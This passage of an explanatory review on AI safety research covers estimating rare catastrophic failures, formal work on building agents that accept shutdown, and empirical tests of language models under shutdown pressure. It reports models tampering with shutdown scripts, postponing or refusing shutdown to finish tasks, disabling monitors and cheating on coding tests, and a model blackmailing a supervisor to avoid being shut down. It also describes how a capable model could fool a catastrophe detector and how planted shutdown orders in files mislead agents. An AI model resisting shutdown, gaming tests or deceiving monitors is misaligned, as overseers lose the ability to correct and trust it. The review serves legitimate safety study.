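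ARC had already tried a modest version of the idea in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, using models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text. The tests compared ways to estimate how often a model would rank a particular word first, for words with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimate was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model. ARC's method split the network's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. It could then combine every first part with every second part, turning *n* observed states into *n*² synthetic ones. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling that used gradients to search for inputs producing the word.

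Parulekar and Liu have questioned how ARC scored the contest. ARC first adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which improved estimates of exactly zero. Without that adjustment, the search methods often returned zero for the rarest words because they found no input that produced them. ARC's method tended to give estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest words. It therefore scored better than Parulekar and Liu's own method under a rule that penalizes underestimates heavily, but not under one that penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. A safety reviewer may well prefer an estimate that errs on the high side.

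Another of ARC's reasons not to rely on search is that a model could fail only on inputs that no search will find. In the same way, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output from SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the function as random. To check whether a model behaves well only during training, ARC suggests choosing a distribution of inputs wide enough to give some small probability to anything the model might meet in use, and then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic on those inputs.

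Developers could also use these estimates to remove failures. If an estimate depends smoothly on the network's weights, they can train the network to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training. With a deduced estimate, training could make a failure less likely even if nobody has ever produced it. But training could also teach the network to fail in ways the estimate misses, so the estimate has to stay accurate as the network is trained to lower it.

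### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC turned its aim into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Take any network architecture *M*. According to the principle, there is an estimator *G* for it, and for every setting θ of the weights there is an explanation π, at most roughly as long as θ, such that for any tolerance ε:

- *G* takes about as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
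- The mean squared error of *G* is at most ε² · Var(M), which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve.
- *G* is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its answer from the structure.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but illustrates it with an example. Suppose the estimator *G* runs a network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time, while the only explanation it has predicts an average output of 0. Sampling would estimate 1, but a mechanistic estimator must give 100/2ⁿ, because there is no structural reason to expect the other inputs to behave like those 100.

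In a first version of the principle, the explanation could contain the answer itself. To prevent this, ARC added a second input *c*, a context chosen at random, and required *G* to be accurate on average over contexts, since a short explanation cannot list the answers for all of them. Another version requires an algorithm that builds the explanation while the network trains, in a comparable amount of time. Building the explanation would then roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

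An estimator that only matches sampling would not be enough for rare disasters. When a failure has a small probability *p*, the variance is also about *p*, so the permitted error is about ε√p. To tell *p* apart from zero, ε must be smaller than √p, and *G* may then need as much time as 1/p runs. For a one-in-a-million failure, that is a million runs, as with ordinary testing. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, because they contain more structure to exploit, but this is not part of the conjecture.

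The results so far concern simple cases. ARC has an algorithm that is competitive with sampling at estimating how often a random direction lies on the positive side of all the planes in a random set. For networks with random weights, ARC uses a method that passes summary statistics such as means, variances and higher-order correlations from layer to layer. In 2025 it had experiments showing that this method is competitive with sampling, and a sketch of a proof. According to Parulekar and Liu, 2026 work on wide random networks found that such methods can outperform sampling, including on rare events.

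Trained networks are harder because the correlations that matter may no longer be the simple ones. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second set of weights is trained.

### Christiano's return and the objections

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who returned that year as ARC's executive director, estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He presents ARC's work as a backup plan for that case. ARC aims to explain how powerful networks behave during training, use those explanations to predict behaviour in new situations, and build a better training loss from the predictions.

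The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising pattern they have found. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which Christiano thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. If the project is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

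ARC largely accepts the objection that explanations may be infeasible to find. In a discussion below the post, Christiano concedes that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks. Explaining AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks, one of which has just 432 parameters, would be a "huge milestone". ARC answers that gradient descent, the procedure that finds a network's weights, could also find the explanation if researchers knew how to set up the search. Christiano is prepared to abandon any method that does not scale as well as training does.

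Such an explanation would be a formal object, possibly as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. *G* would not check whether the explanation was true. ARC argues that checking is unnecessary when the explanation grows alongside the network, because a solution would come with a guarantee of accuracy. But the guarantee would cover only average accuracy over the random choices made in training, so the estimate for a particular network could still be bad.

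A network trained on real data also contains facts about the world that researchers could not derive by analysing its computation. ARC plans to represent those facts with machine learning and to take them as given when explaining the network's behaviour. The programme would therefore combine a designed estimator with learned explanations and facts, so its safety would still depend partly on how well the learned parts generalise.

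The catastrophe detector raises a similar problem. In ARC's plan, it could be a team of language models that investigate each output. A model more capable than these investigators could learn to fool them. Even an accurate estimate would then cover only the catastrophes that the detector flags, and training to lower that probability would not necessarily make the model safer. ARC acknowledges the problem and believes its research can address it, but has mostly set it aside while it works on estimation.

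As a partial reply, Christiano suggests that developers use the estimator to predict how likely an incident would be to look terrible if people investigated it. That probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. If the model could deceive that investigation too, developers could predict what a much larger one would find if it took place at the most damning moment, with every AI system switched off. Nobody would have to carry out the investigation, because the estimator would only predict its result. Christiano thinks such predictions would achieve most of what ARC wants, but calls the approach "still far from bulletproof", since some takeovers might escape any investigation.

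## Can an agent be built so that it accepts correction by construction?

Nobody can find and remove every failure in advance, so people also need to be able to stop a system that has begun to go wrong. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to write a goal that would make an agent accept being stopped. They imagined an agent with a shutdown button and a utility function, a score that the agent acts to make as high as possible on average. They wanted a score with five effects:

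1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. Any agent it builds, or turns itself into, also obeys shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its ordinary task.

They knew of no utility function that achieved all five.

### Why a single score goes wrong

Suppose a delivery robot expects to score 10 points from the rest of its round, and there is a 40% chance that someone will press its button. The robot can leave the button alone. It can hide the button, which makes a press impossible but costs a point's worth of deliveries. Or it can drive badly on purpose, which raises the chance of a press to 90% and costs a point if nobody presses. The designers must decide how many points the robot gets for shutting down when asked. Its expected scores are then:

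| Points for shutting down when asked | Leave the button alone | Hide it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 14 | 9 | 18.9 |

The robot hides the button if the reward for shutting down is too low, and provokes someone into pressing it if the reward is too high. It leaves the button alone only when the designers set the reward between 7.5 and 10.2. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both failures. The safe range also changes with the reward the robot expects from continuing to work, so a setting that works on a quiet day is too low after a large order comes in.

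### Making the agent indifferent

Utility indifference, a technique due to the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, recalculates the shutdown reward for each action, so that the agent always expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. According to *Utility indifference*, a page on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong's original version was the first technical proposal for solving the shutdown problem, though it did not succeed. Soares and colleagues analyse a variant. Let U_N be the score for the ordinary task and U_S a score for shutting down properly. If the agent takes action *a* and someone then presses the button, it receives U_S plus an adjustment:

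f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first term makes up for what the agent loses by leaving its work undone, and the second cancels whatever it expected to gain from shutting down. An agent with this score shuts down when asked, and it will not sacrifice anything merely to make a press more or less likely.

An agent made indifferent to shutdown can still fail to keep shutdown possible. Suppose it writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery obey shutdown commands takes a little effort, and the adjustment that makes the agent indifferent fully offsets any loss from leaving that work out, so the agent will skip it however little effort it takes. *Human Control* (2023) likewise finds that indifference need not give an agent any reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working.

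In the other failure, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. But it could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score given no press would be 10, and the adjustment would give the agent 10 after a press as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. Soares and colleagues warn that a more capable agent might commit itself to doing something destructive after any disappointing result, so that people would shut it down. They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem, but expect the machinery problem to be harder.

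They also reject the obvious fix of penalizing deception and manipulation, because an agent with a reason to manipulate people would search for methods that the penalty's definition does not cover. They think running such a search is unwise even if it is likely to fail.

### Thornley's theorem

These failures might seem peculiar to agents that maximise a score. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves a more general result. At some moment an agent can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects the probability of a press, but not what happens afterwards in either case. A lottery is a set of possible courses of events with a probability for each, and the agent never takes an action when it prefers another one. The theorem has six conditions:

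- The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
- The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and judges its present options accordingly.
- The agent does not care in itself whether it tried to manipulate the button.
- If the agent is indifferent between two prospects, it does not mind probability shifting from one to the other.
- If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
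- The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y to a lower chance.

If all six conditions hold, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed will reliably try to cause it.

An agent with no preference either way escapes this result, but Thornley's second theorem limits how often a useful agent can lack a preference. The theorem also assumes completeness, meaning that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. For example, an agent might discover between zero and five facts before an early or a late shutdown, and prefer more facts to fewer in each case. Of the 36 possible pairs of an early and a late outcome, the agent can be indifferent in at most six,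 so it has a preference in at least 30.

A third theorem is that more patient agents will give up more to control the shutdown button, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful. For example, an agent that would give up 50 facts now to gain 101 at the next step would also, on mild assumptions, give up 50 now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from gaining the 101.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

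Thornley's preferred solution is to give up completeness. The agent has preferences only between trajectories (courses of events) of the same length. A delivery robot would prefer five parcels to four before a shutdown at noon, and five to four before a shutdown at six, but it would have no preference between any noon outcome and any six o'clock outcome. This differs from indifference, because a robot that is exactly indifferent between two outcomes will prefer one of them once it is slightly improved. A robot with a gap in its preferences can still lack a preference after the improvement.

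Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes how Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues train agents to behave this way. Their reward scheme, DReST, pays less when an agent keeps choosing the same trajectory length, so the agent does best by varying it. They measure the result in two ways, where P(l) is the probability that a run has length *l*:

- Neutrality = −Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l)
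- Usefulness = Σ P(l) · (coins expected at length l) / (most coins expected at length l)

With two possible lengths, neutrality reaches its maximum of 1 when the agent chooses each length half the time. In small grid worlds, agents trained with DReST scored close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that this definition of usefulness leaves out a large loss. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or delay its shutdown and collect 100. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each option half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet it gets the maximum score for usefulness. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the gap. A defender can reply that the loss arises only where the agent controls how long it runs, and people want to keep that control for themselves. But the neutral agent still delays its shutdown half the time in this example. The training is meant to make the agent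 unwilling to sacrifice anything for a delay, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent will decline a delay when it has nothing to lose.

Hudson (2026) also objects, in *Corrigibility Transformation*, that an agent that plans separately for each run length may still fall short of corrigibility. When it plans for the longer run, it treats surviving a shutdown command as certain, even if the chance is tiny.

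### Treating a shutdown request as evidence

In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, the agent's goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to the human, and switching the agent off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth −5 on average. If the agent waits, and the human knows the action's value, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 5 on average. The agent leaves the switch alone because the human's decision gives it useful information.

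This incentive depends on what the human knows. If the agent knows that the action is worth 10, but the human does not and would block it 40% of the time, waiting is worth 6 and acting is worth 10. An agent whose goals exactly match the human's will then bypass the human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that giving either player more information can make the agent defer more or defer less. One reason is that the decision to wait itself conveys information, as *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) points out.

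Soares and colleagues raise a deeper objection. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and the agent is unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better. It will learn which drug people respond to, but it will resist being switched off to stop the drugging, because it is unsure only about how to achieve the mistaken goal the programmers gave it.

Thorstad nevertheless thinks the idea exposes missing premises in the case for expecting agents to resist shutdown. Thornley's theorem concerns an agent deciding what to do about a button before anyone has asked it to shut down. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting off the ground, but drops it when told to. An agent can likewise learn from an urgent request that carrying on may lead to disaster, and this can change its preference. An agent that cares about respecting people's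 wishes also violates the theorem's third condition, because it minds having manipulated the button after a request. The conclusion that agents will resist shutdown even when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe depends on assuming that they are badly confused about human preferences or barely care about them. Thorstad finds no adequate defence of that assumption, and considers the existing shutdown experiments on language models too limited to support it.

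Thorstad makes similar criticisms of two other arguments. One is that self-preservation helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals at once, including human welfare, and a catastrophe would hinder many of them. The other, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that performs perfectly on the training situations. If so, we could learn nothing from training about behaviour in a new situation. Thorstad replies that models do generalise, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

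Thornley has a partial answer, because the theorem is mainly useful for showing developers that they can be confident an agent will leave its shutdown button alone only if they are confident it violates at least one of the theorem's conditions. Training might teach the agent to dislike manipulating the button, but the agent might instead learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training. Its aversion might also be too weak when an unusually large opportunity arises. Thorstad's argument makes shutdown resistance look less inevitable, but it doesn't give developers a way to check for it. The theorems are therefore weak support for the impossibility claim and better support for the evidence claim.

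### Making correction, or shutdown, the goal

Designers could remove ordinary goals that conflict with correction. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose models whose only goal is to keep a designated person, the principal, able to understand, correct and control them. Such a model would preserve itself only to serve the principal. They hope that a nearly corrigible model would try to become more corrigible, because it could then serve the principal better. They propose to test this on models of increasing size, using fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but they report no results.

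Potham and Harms use examples to show how subtle the goal of corrigibility is. A corrigible agent that finds a refrigerator door open should close it, because spoiled food cannot be restored, and then tell its principal. An agent is not corrigible if it donates the good tins to a food bank when told to throw away all the food in a pantry, or if it refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. A purely corrigible model is therefore only as safe as its principal, and Potham and Harms add technical limits that would block some harmful actions whatever the principal commands. Those limits would have to come from something other than the model's single goal.

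*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers the opposite approach of making shutdown the agent's main goal and useful work its second choice. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) had already defended a similar proposal. Conitzer would put the agent in a weak inner sandbox, with a shutdown button just outside it and a much stronger sandbox around both. Any dangerous ability, such as unrestricted web access, should offer a quick way to the button, so an agent that became too capable would switch itself off. For this to work, the designers would have to anticipate every dangerous ability. The agent might also create other AI systems to keep itself off, and an agent trained to complete every task might finish its other work before shutting down. Conitzer notes that developers may have to teach the shutdown goal through imperfect training, which can produce a system that appears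 to have the goal only during evaluation.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson starts from the observation that an agent which can refuse a correction for free has no reason to spend effort preventing one. The corrigibility transformation therefore gives the agent a free option to refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown. It then scores each action by the long-term value *Q* that the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused updates, and adds a small bonus δ if the agent in fact accepts them:

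R = Q(action, refusing updates) + δ · 1[agent accepts updates]

The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action, before carrying it out, and gives no weight to later rewards. It therefore gains nothing by surviving to collect more.

In the off-switch grid from earlier, ordinary training taught the agent to take a detour and disable interruptions. The transformed reward values the direct route as if no interruption had occurred, so an agent that accepts interruptions gets 40 + δ for the direct route and 35 + δ for the detour. It therefore takes the direct route and lets people interrupt it.

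The same change removes the coin-toss problem. The reward is calculated as if the agent would refuse the shutdown, so pressing the button after tails cannot save it from a bad result. Watching the coin is worth 5, and building the arm is worth 5 minus the cost of the arm. Soares and colleagues had suggested this kind of counterfactual reasoning.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and does not reduce performance before the first request for an update. The proof assumes that the original goal assigns no value to its own preservation, and that the agent's goal affects the world only through the agent's actions. In a grid experiment with one official and one unofficial source of shutdown signals, the transformation usually produced the intended behaviour. Agents hard-coded to accept official updates almost never behaved as intended, which illustrates why forcing an agent to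 obey a signal is not enough if the agent can stop the signal from being sent.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in a prompt. The models took coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor that could shut them down watched. When they had a way to disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of trials under the original goal and 1% under the transformed goal. They still cheated in 92% of trials under the transformed goal, so accepting oversight did not keep them from cheating.

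The transformation does not discourage an agent from preventing an update when it loses nothing by doing so. It also does not stop an agent from doing serious damage before anyone objects. Hudson extends the transformation to agents that the agent creates, but this requires a list of the actions that would create an incorrigible agent.

### Five ranked utilities

Another approach is to keep safety and task performance separate and make safety count for more. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for a loss of another. Nayebi uses ordinary weights, but sets them far enough apart to have a similar effect. In the single-step version, an agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve its action. These weights satisfy Nayebi's conditions:

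| What the utility measures | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for human approval | −1 or 1 | α₁ = 7 |
| Keeping the off switch usable | −1 to 0 | α₂ = 5 |
| Saying only true things | −1 or 1 | α₃ = 4 |
| Avoiding irreversible effects | −1 to 0 | α₄ = 3 |
| Doing the task well | −B to B | α₅ = 1 |

An agent that maximises the total always waits for approval, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. Moving from acting to waiting gains it 2α₁, while the most it can lose on the other utilities is 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅. Nayebi calls the difference a safety margin, and there are three of them. Take B = 1, and let c_min, the penalty for an irreversible effect, be −1:

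- Waiting: Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 14 − 8 − 3 − 2 = 1
- Truthfulness: Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 8 − 3 − 2 = 3
- Reversibility: Δ₃ = −c_min · α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 3 − 2 = 1

In practice the agent would have learned estimates of these utilities and would not maximise them perfectly. Let ε_model be the error in its total score and ε_plan the amount by which its behaviour falls short of the best possible. Nayebi proves that

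P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) · (ε_plan + 4ε_model)

where a failure means acting or switching off without approval, lying, or causing an irreversible effect. The constant is 1 + 1/3 + 1 = 7/3. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is 7/3 × 0.05, or about 12%.

That guarantee is weak, even though it requires errors that are very small relative to a total score that can range from −20 to 12. The model error is also a maximum over all possible histories. Nayebi's abstract describes learning each utility to a small mean-squared error, but the theorem needs the score to be accurate in every situation, which ordinary training does not ensure. With perfect planning, an error of 0.11 in a single history pushes the bound above 100%. The most important utility must also be the most accurate, because it has a weight of 7. An error of 0.0015 in judging whether the agent deferred would use up the whole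 allowance of 0.01.

The guarantee weakens further when the agent acts over many steps, because it then requires each margin to exceed 2 · B_max · γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on rewards one step ahead and B_max is the largest possible reward in one step. With these weights, B_max is 20 and the smallest margin is 1, so γ must be below 1/41. Such an agent would give almost no weight to rewards one step ahead, whereas reinforcement learning often uses values of γ such as 0.99. Other weights help only a little, because the first three must each exceed the fourth, which alone keeps γ below 1/9. Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards for more patient agents. Thornley describes a similar conflict between patience and willingness to shut down.

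Even perfect corrigibility would not guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi gives the example of a careless overseer who approves everything, including harmful actions.

An attacker might also alter the agent after its designers have finished. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one can construct an agent that violates corrigibility if and only if that program halts. A checker that worked in every case could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Like the theorem of Melo and colleagues, this result does not rule out proofs about particular agents.

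Nayebi also shows that if the checker looks only a limited number of steps ahead, a randomised procedure can settle the question in a reasonable time, and the developer can prove the result without revealing the model's weights. The certificate does not cover anything the agent does beyond those steps. If the procedure samples runs, the rule of three also limits how rare a violation it can exclude.

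### What training still has to supply

In most of these designs, people fix the structure and training supplies its content. In Nayebi's design, people choose the five utilities and their weights, but a model has to learn what counts as deference, truth or an irreversible effect. Nayebi suggests estimating deference from the probability that a language model produces a stop marker, truthfulness from checks against retrieved documents, and task performance from ordinary human feedback, and describes what remains as the standard machine-learning problem of data coverage and generalisation. This includes the rare cases that ordinary training is least likely to cover.

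Hudson's design similarly depends on learning. In complex environments, a part of the network called a critic has to learn the value each action would have if the agent refused updates. If the critic overrates an action that happens to disable the off switch, the agent will take that action while still collecting its bonus for accepting updates. Hudson argues that the reward never encourages spending effort to avoid correction, even if the trained network is not well described as pursuing a goal. This is a reason to expect corrigible behaviour, but nobody has yet proved that the trained network will have it.

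"Designed" therefore applies most securely to the reward and the available actions. Hudson's agents behaved differently when only the arrangement of rewards and choices changed, which supports the set-up claim. The evidence claim remains largely open, because developers can read a reward's formula but still have to find out what a network trained on it has learned.

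## How well does trained acceptance of correction hold under pressure?

Today's language models do not use designs like Thornley's or Nayebi's. Any tendency they have to stop when told comes from ordinary training, and researchers test it by giving a model a reason to continue.

### Maths problems and a shutdown script

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, the group behind the robot dog trials, ran what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. Thirteen models each worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, each received a warning that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions, for instance by tampering with the script. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and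 GPT-5, and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

Telling the models in the user's message to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 0% of runs for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to shut down even if this interfered with its task, and in 2% when told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. When the team's prompt said that shutdown took priority and that the models could comply by continuing to run the same command, all three models tested stopped resisting. None resisted even when the prompt added that the model would be wiped and replaced. The models also complied every time when the shutdown order arrived after they had finished the problems. In a one-week replication published by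 BlueDot, which runs training projects in AI safety, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs despite instructions to allow shutdown. It never resisted with DeepMind's wording, although by the rule of three, 100 runs without resistance are compatible with a rate of up to 3%.

The reanalysis is good evidence against a survival drive, since a model that wanted to survive should resist most when it faces being wiped. It is weaker evidence that the models are safe, because Thornley's theorem does not assume a survival instinct, and an agent that avoids shutdown because its task is unfinished behaves much as the theorem predicts. The clarified prompt worked because someone had noticed this conflict and written a rule for it, which operators can't do for conflicts they haven't foreseen.

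Thorstad points out, however, that no model in the experiment would have done significant harm by carrying on. Under clearer instructions, resistance was largely confined to Grok 4, so most of the results could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The experiment shows that resistance can occur and that wording strongly affects it, but it tested only one task, so it can't show how often resistance occurs elsewhere.

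### Interrupting recorded work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, describe a test with much more variety. They take a recording of an agent at work, cut it off at some point, insert a shutdown request and see how a model responds. They used 50 recordings from each of three collections:

- SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair faults in real software
- Terminal-Bench 2, in which agents do jobs at a command line
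- SWE-chat, which contains real developers' sessions with a coding agent

The researchers interrupted each recording at ten points with six kinds of request, including a plain order to stop and a warning that the computing budget was nearly used up. Repeating this for seven models gave 63,000 tests.

The agent could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. An operator computes this signature from the message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key's holder signed that exact message. The agent's instructions identified the operator's key, and a controller outside the agent's reach carried out the check.

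Agents postponed, refused or kept working in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small open-weight model, had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings. Grok 4.6 never exceeded 0.4%, which contrasts with Grok 4's result in the maths experiment, though the two tests are too different to compare directly.

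A model can have a low non-compliance rate without always stopping, because Biyani and colleagues counted empty or malformed replies separately. Fable 5 was never non-compliant on Terminal-Bench, but it registered a decision to stop in only 93.9% of runs. If its 3,000 runs were independent, they would put an upper bound of about 0.1% on its non-compliance rate. But the runs came from just 50 tasks, and if runs on the same task always turned out alike, the bound would be about 6%.

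Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and still didn't stop. These cases made up 61% of the non-compliance on SWE-chat, but the share is high because agents there verified most requests. Agents failed to comply with about 1.1% of verified requests on SWE-chat, 0.9% on Terminal-Bench and 0.3% on SWE-bench. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies whose stated reasons were classified, the agent agreed to stop but mistakenly issued the command for postponing.

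Other replies look more like the conflict in the maths experiment. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". When it was told to stop because its budget was running out, it hurried to apply its fix first. Agents openly put the task ahead of the order in 12% of non-compliant replies on SWE-bench, 22% on Terminal-Bench and 26% on SWE-chat. These figures cover only stated reasons, and about half of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench gave none.

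The timing of the request also mattered, but the direction of the effect varied. DeepSeek V4 Pro's non-compliance on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% near the start of a recording to 6.1% near the end, when agents more often said they had nearly finished. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mostly because the model stopped dismissing requests as suspicious.

These results suggest that several models rarely resist correction on software tasks, but they also include clear cases in which trained models did not comply. Each test begins when the request arrives, so an agent that would have persuaded its operator not to send one could still get a perfect score. The agents also had only the goals in their instructions, and an agent that had acquired a harmful goal in training might resist more.

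### Real requests and planted ones

In earlier runs, Biyani and colleagues sent the same six requests as plain text, with no signature to check. Fable 5's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench was 23% in those runs, compared with 0% in the main tests. Some of that difference arises because the earlier runs counted a reply with no decision as non-compliant. The share of runs in which the agent stopped gives a fairer comparison.

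They also hid a shutdown order in files and query results that agents read during their work, as an attacker might. Stopping is the wrong response to such an order. The Terminal-Bench results were:

| Model | Stopped for real requests, with signature check | Stopped for real requests, no check | Stopped for planted requests, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
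| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without the check, the models that stopped most reliably for real requests tended to be the easiest to fool. An agent that sees only text has to estimate who wrote it:

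odds(operator wrote it | text) = prior odds · P(text | operator) / P(text | attacker)

If an attacker copies the operator's wording, the final ratio is 1, so the wording gives no information about whether the request is genuine. The agent must decide how sure it needs to be that a request is genuine before it stops. Training it to stop more readily also makes it obey more planted requests.

Some models still seem to use the position of the text as a clue, since an order inside a data file is less likely to come from the operator. The planted orders were all worded as an emergency halt from a human overseer. When a real request used that wording, Fable 5 stopped 96% of the time and Kimi K3 stopped every time. Of the 32 planted copies, Fable 5 stopped for only one and Kimi K3 for five. The trade-off is therefore weaker than the table suggests, at least until an attacker can write where the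 operator normally writes.

With a cryptographic signature, the agent doesn't have to guess whether a request is genuine. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, so the probability that an attacker produces one is practically zero. The agent can therefore obey every verified request and ignore the rest, without having to obey more fake requests in order to ignore fewer genuine ones. This is a designed property in the strict sense, because it comes from the mathematics of the signature scheme and does not depend on how well the model judges tone or context.

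Training still has to teach the agent to ask for the check and to stop afterwards. GPT-5.6-Sol obtained a check on only 7% of Terminal-Bench requests and stopped for almost all of them anyway. An agent that stops without checking gets little protection against forged requests. Biyani and colleagues did not test planted requests with the check available, so nobody has yet measured how much it helps. DeepSeek stopped less often on Terminal-Bench when the check was available. A fifth of its replies there registered no decision, possibly because the protocol gave it more formatting to get wrong.

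### Teaching the reasons for accepting correction

The best-known test of resistance under pressure is Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment experiment. Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, in which the model had no tools and took no actions of its own. To see what would fill the gap, they trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each one misbehaved, averaged over scenarios that invited blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

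| Extra training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Ten thousand examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation made only a small difference. The advice data worked as well as the best of the other sets with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the user always faced the dilemma and the AI never had to act. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, and without that step the rate was 19%.

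In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of this material was aimed at the blackmail scenario. The benefit also persisted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make the model harmless.

This is strong evidence against the idea that training can only teach a model to handle cases it has already seen. It also shows that training directly on a test can hide a problem while leaving most of it in place, and make the test less useful for finding it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on imitations of the test scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods.

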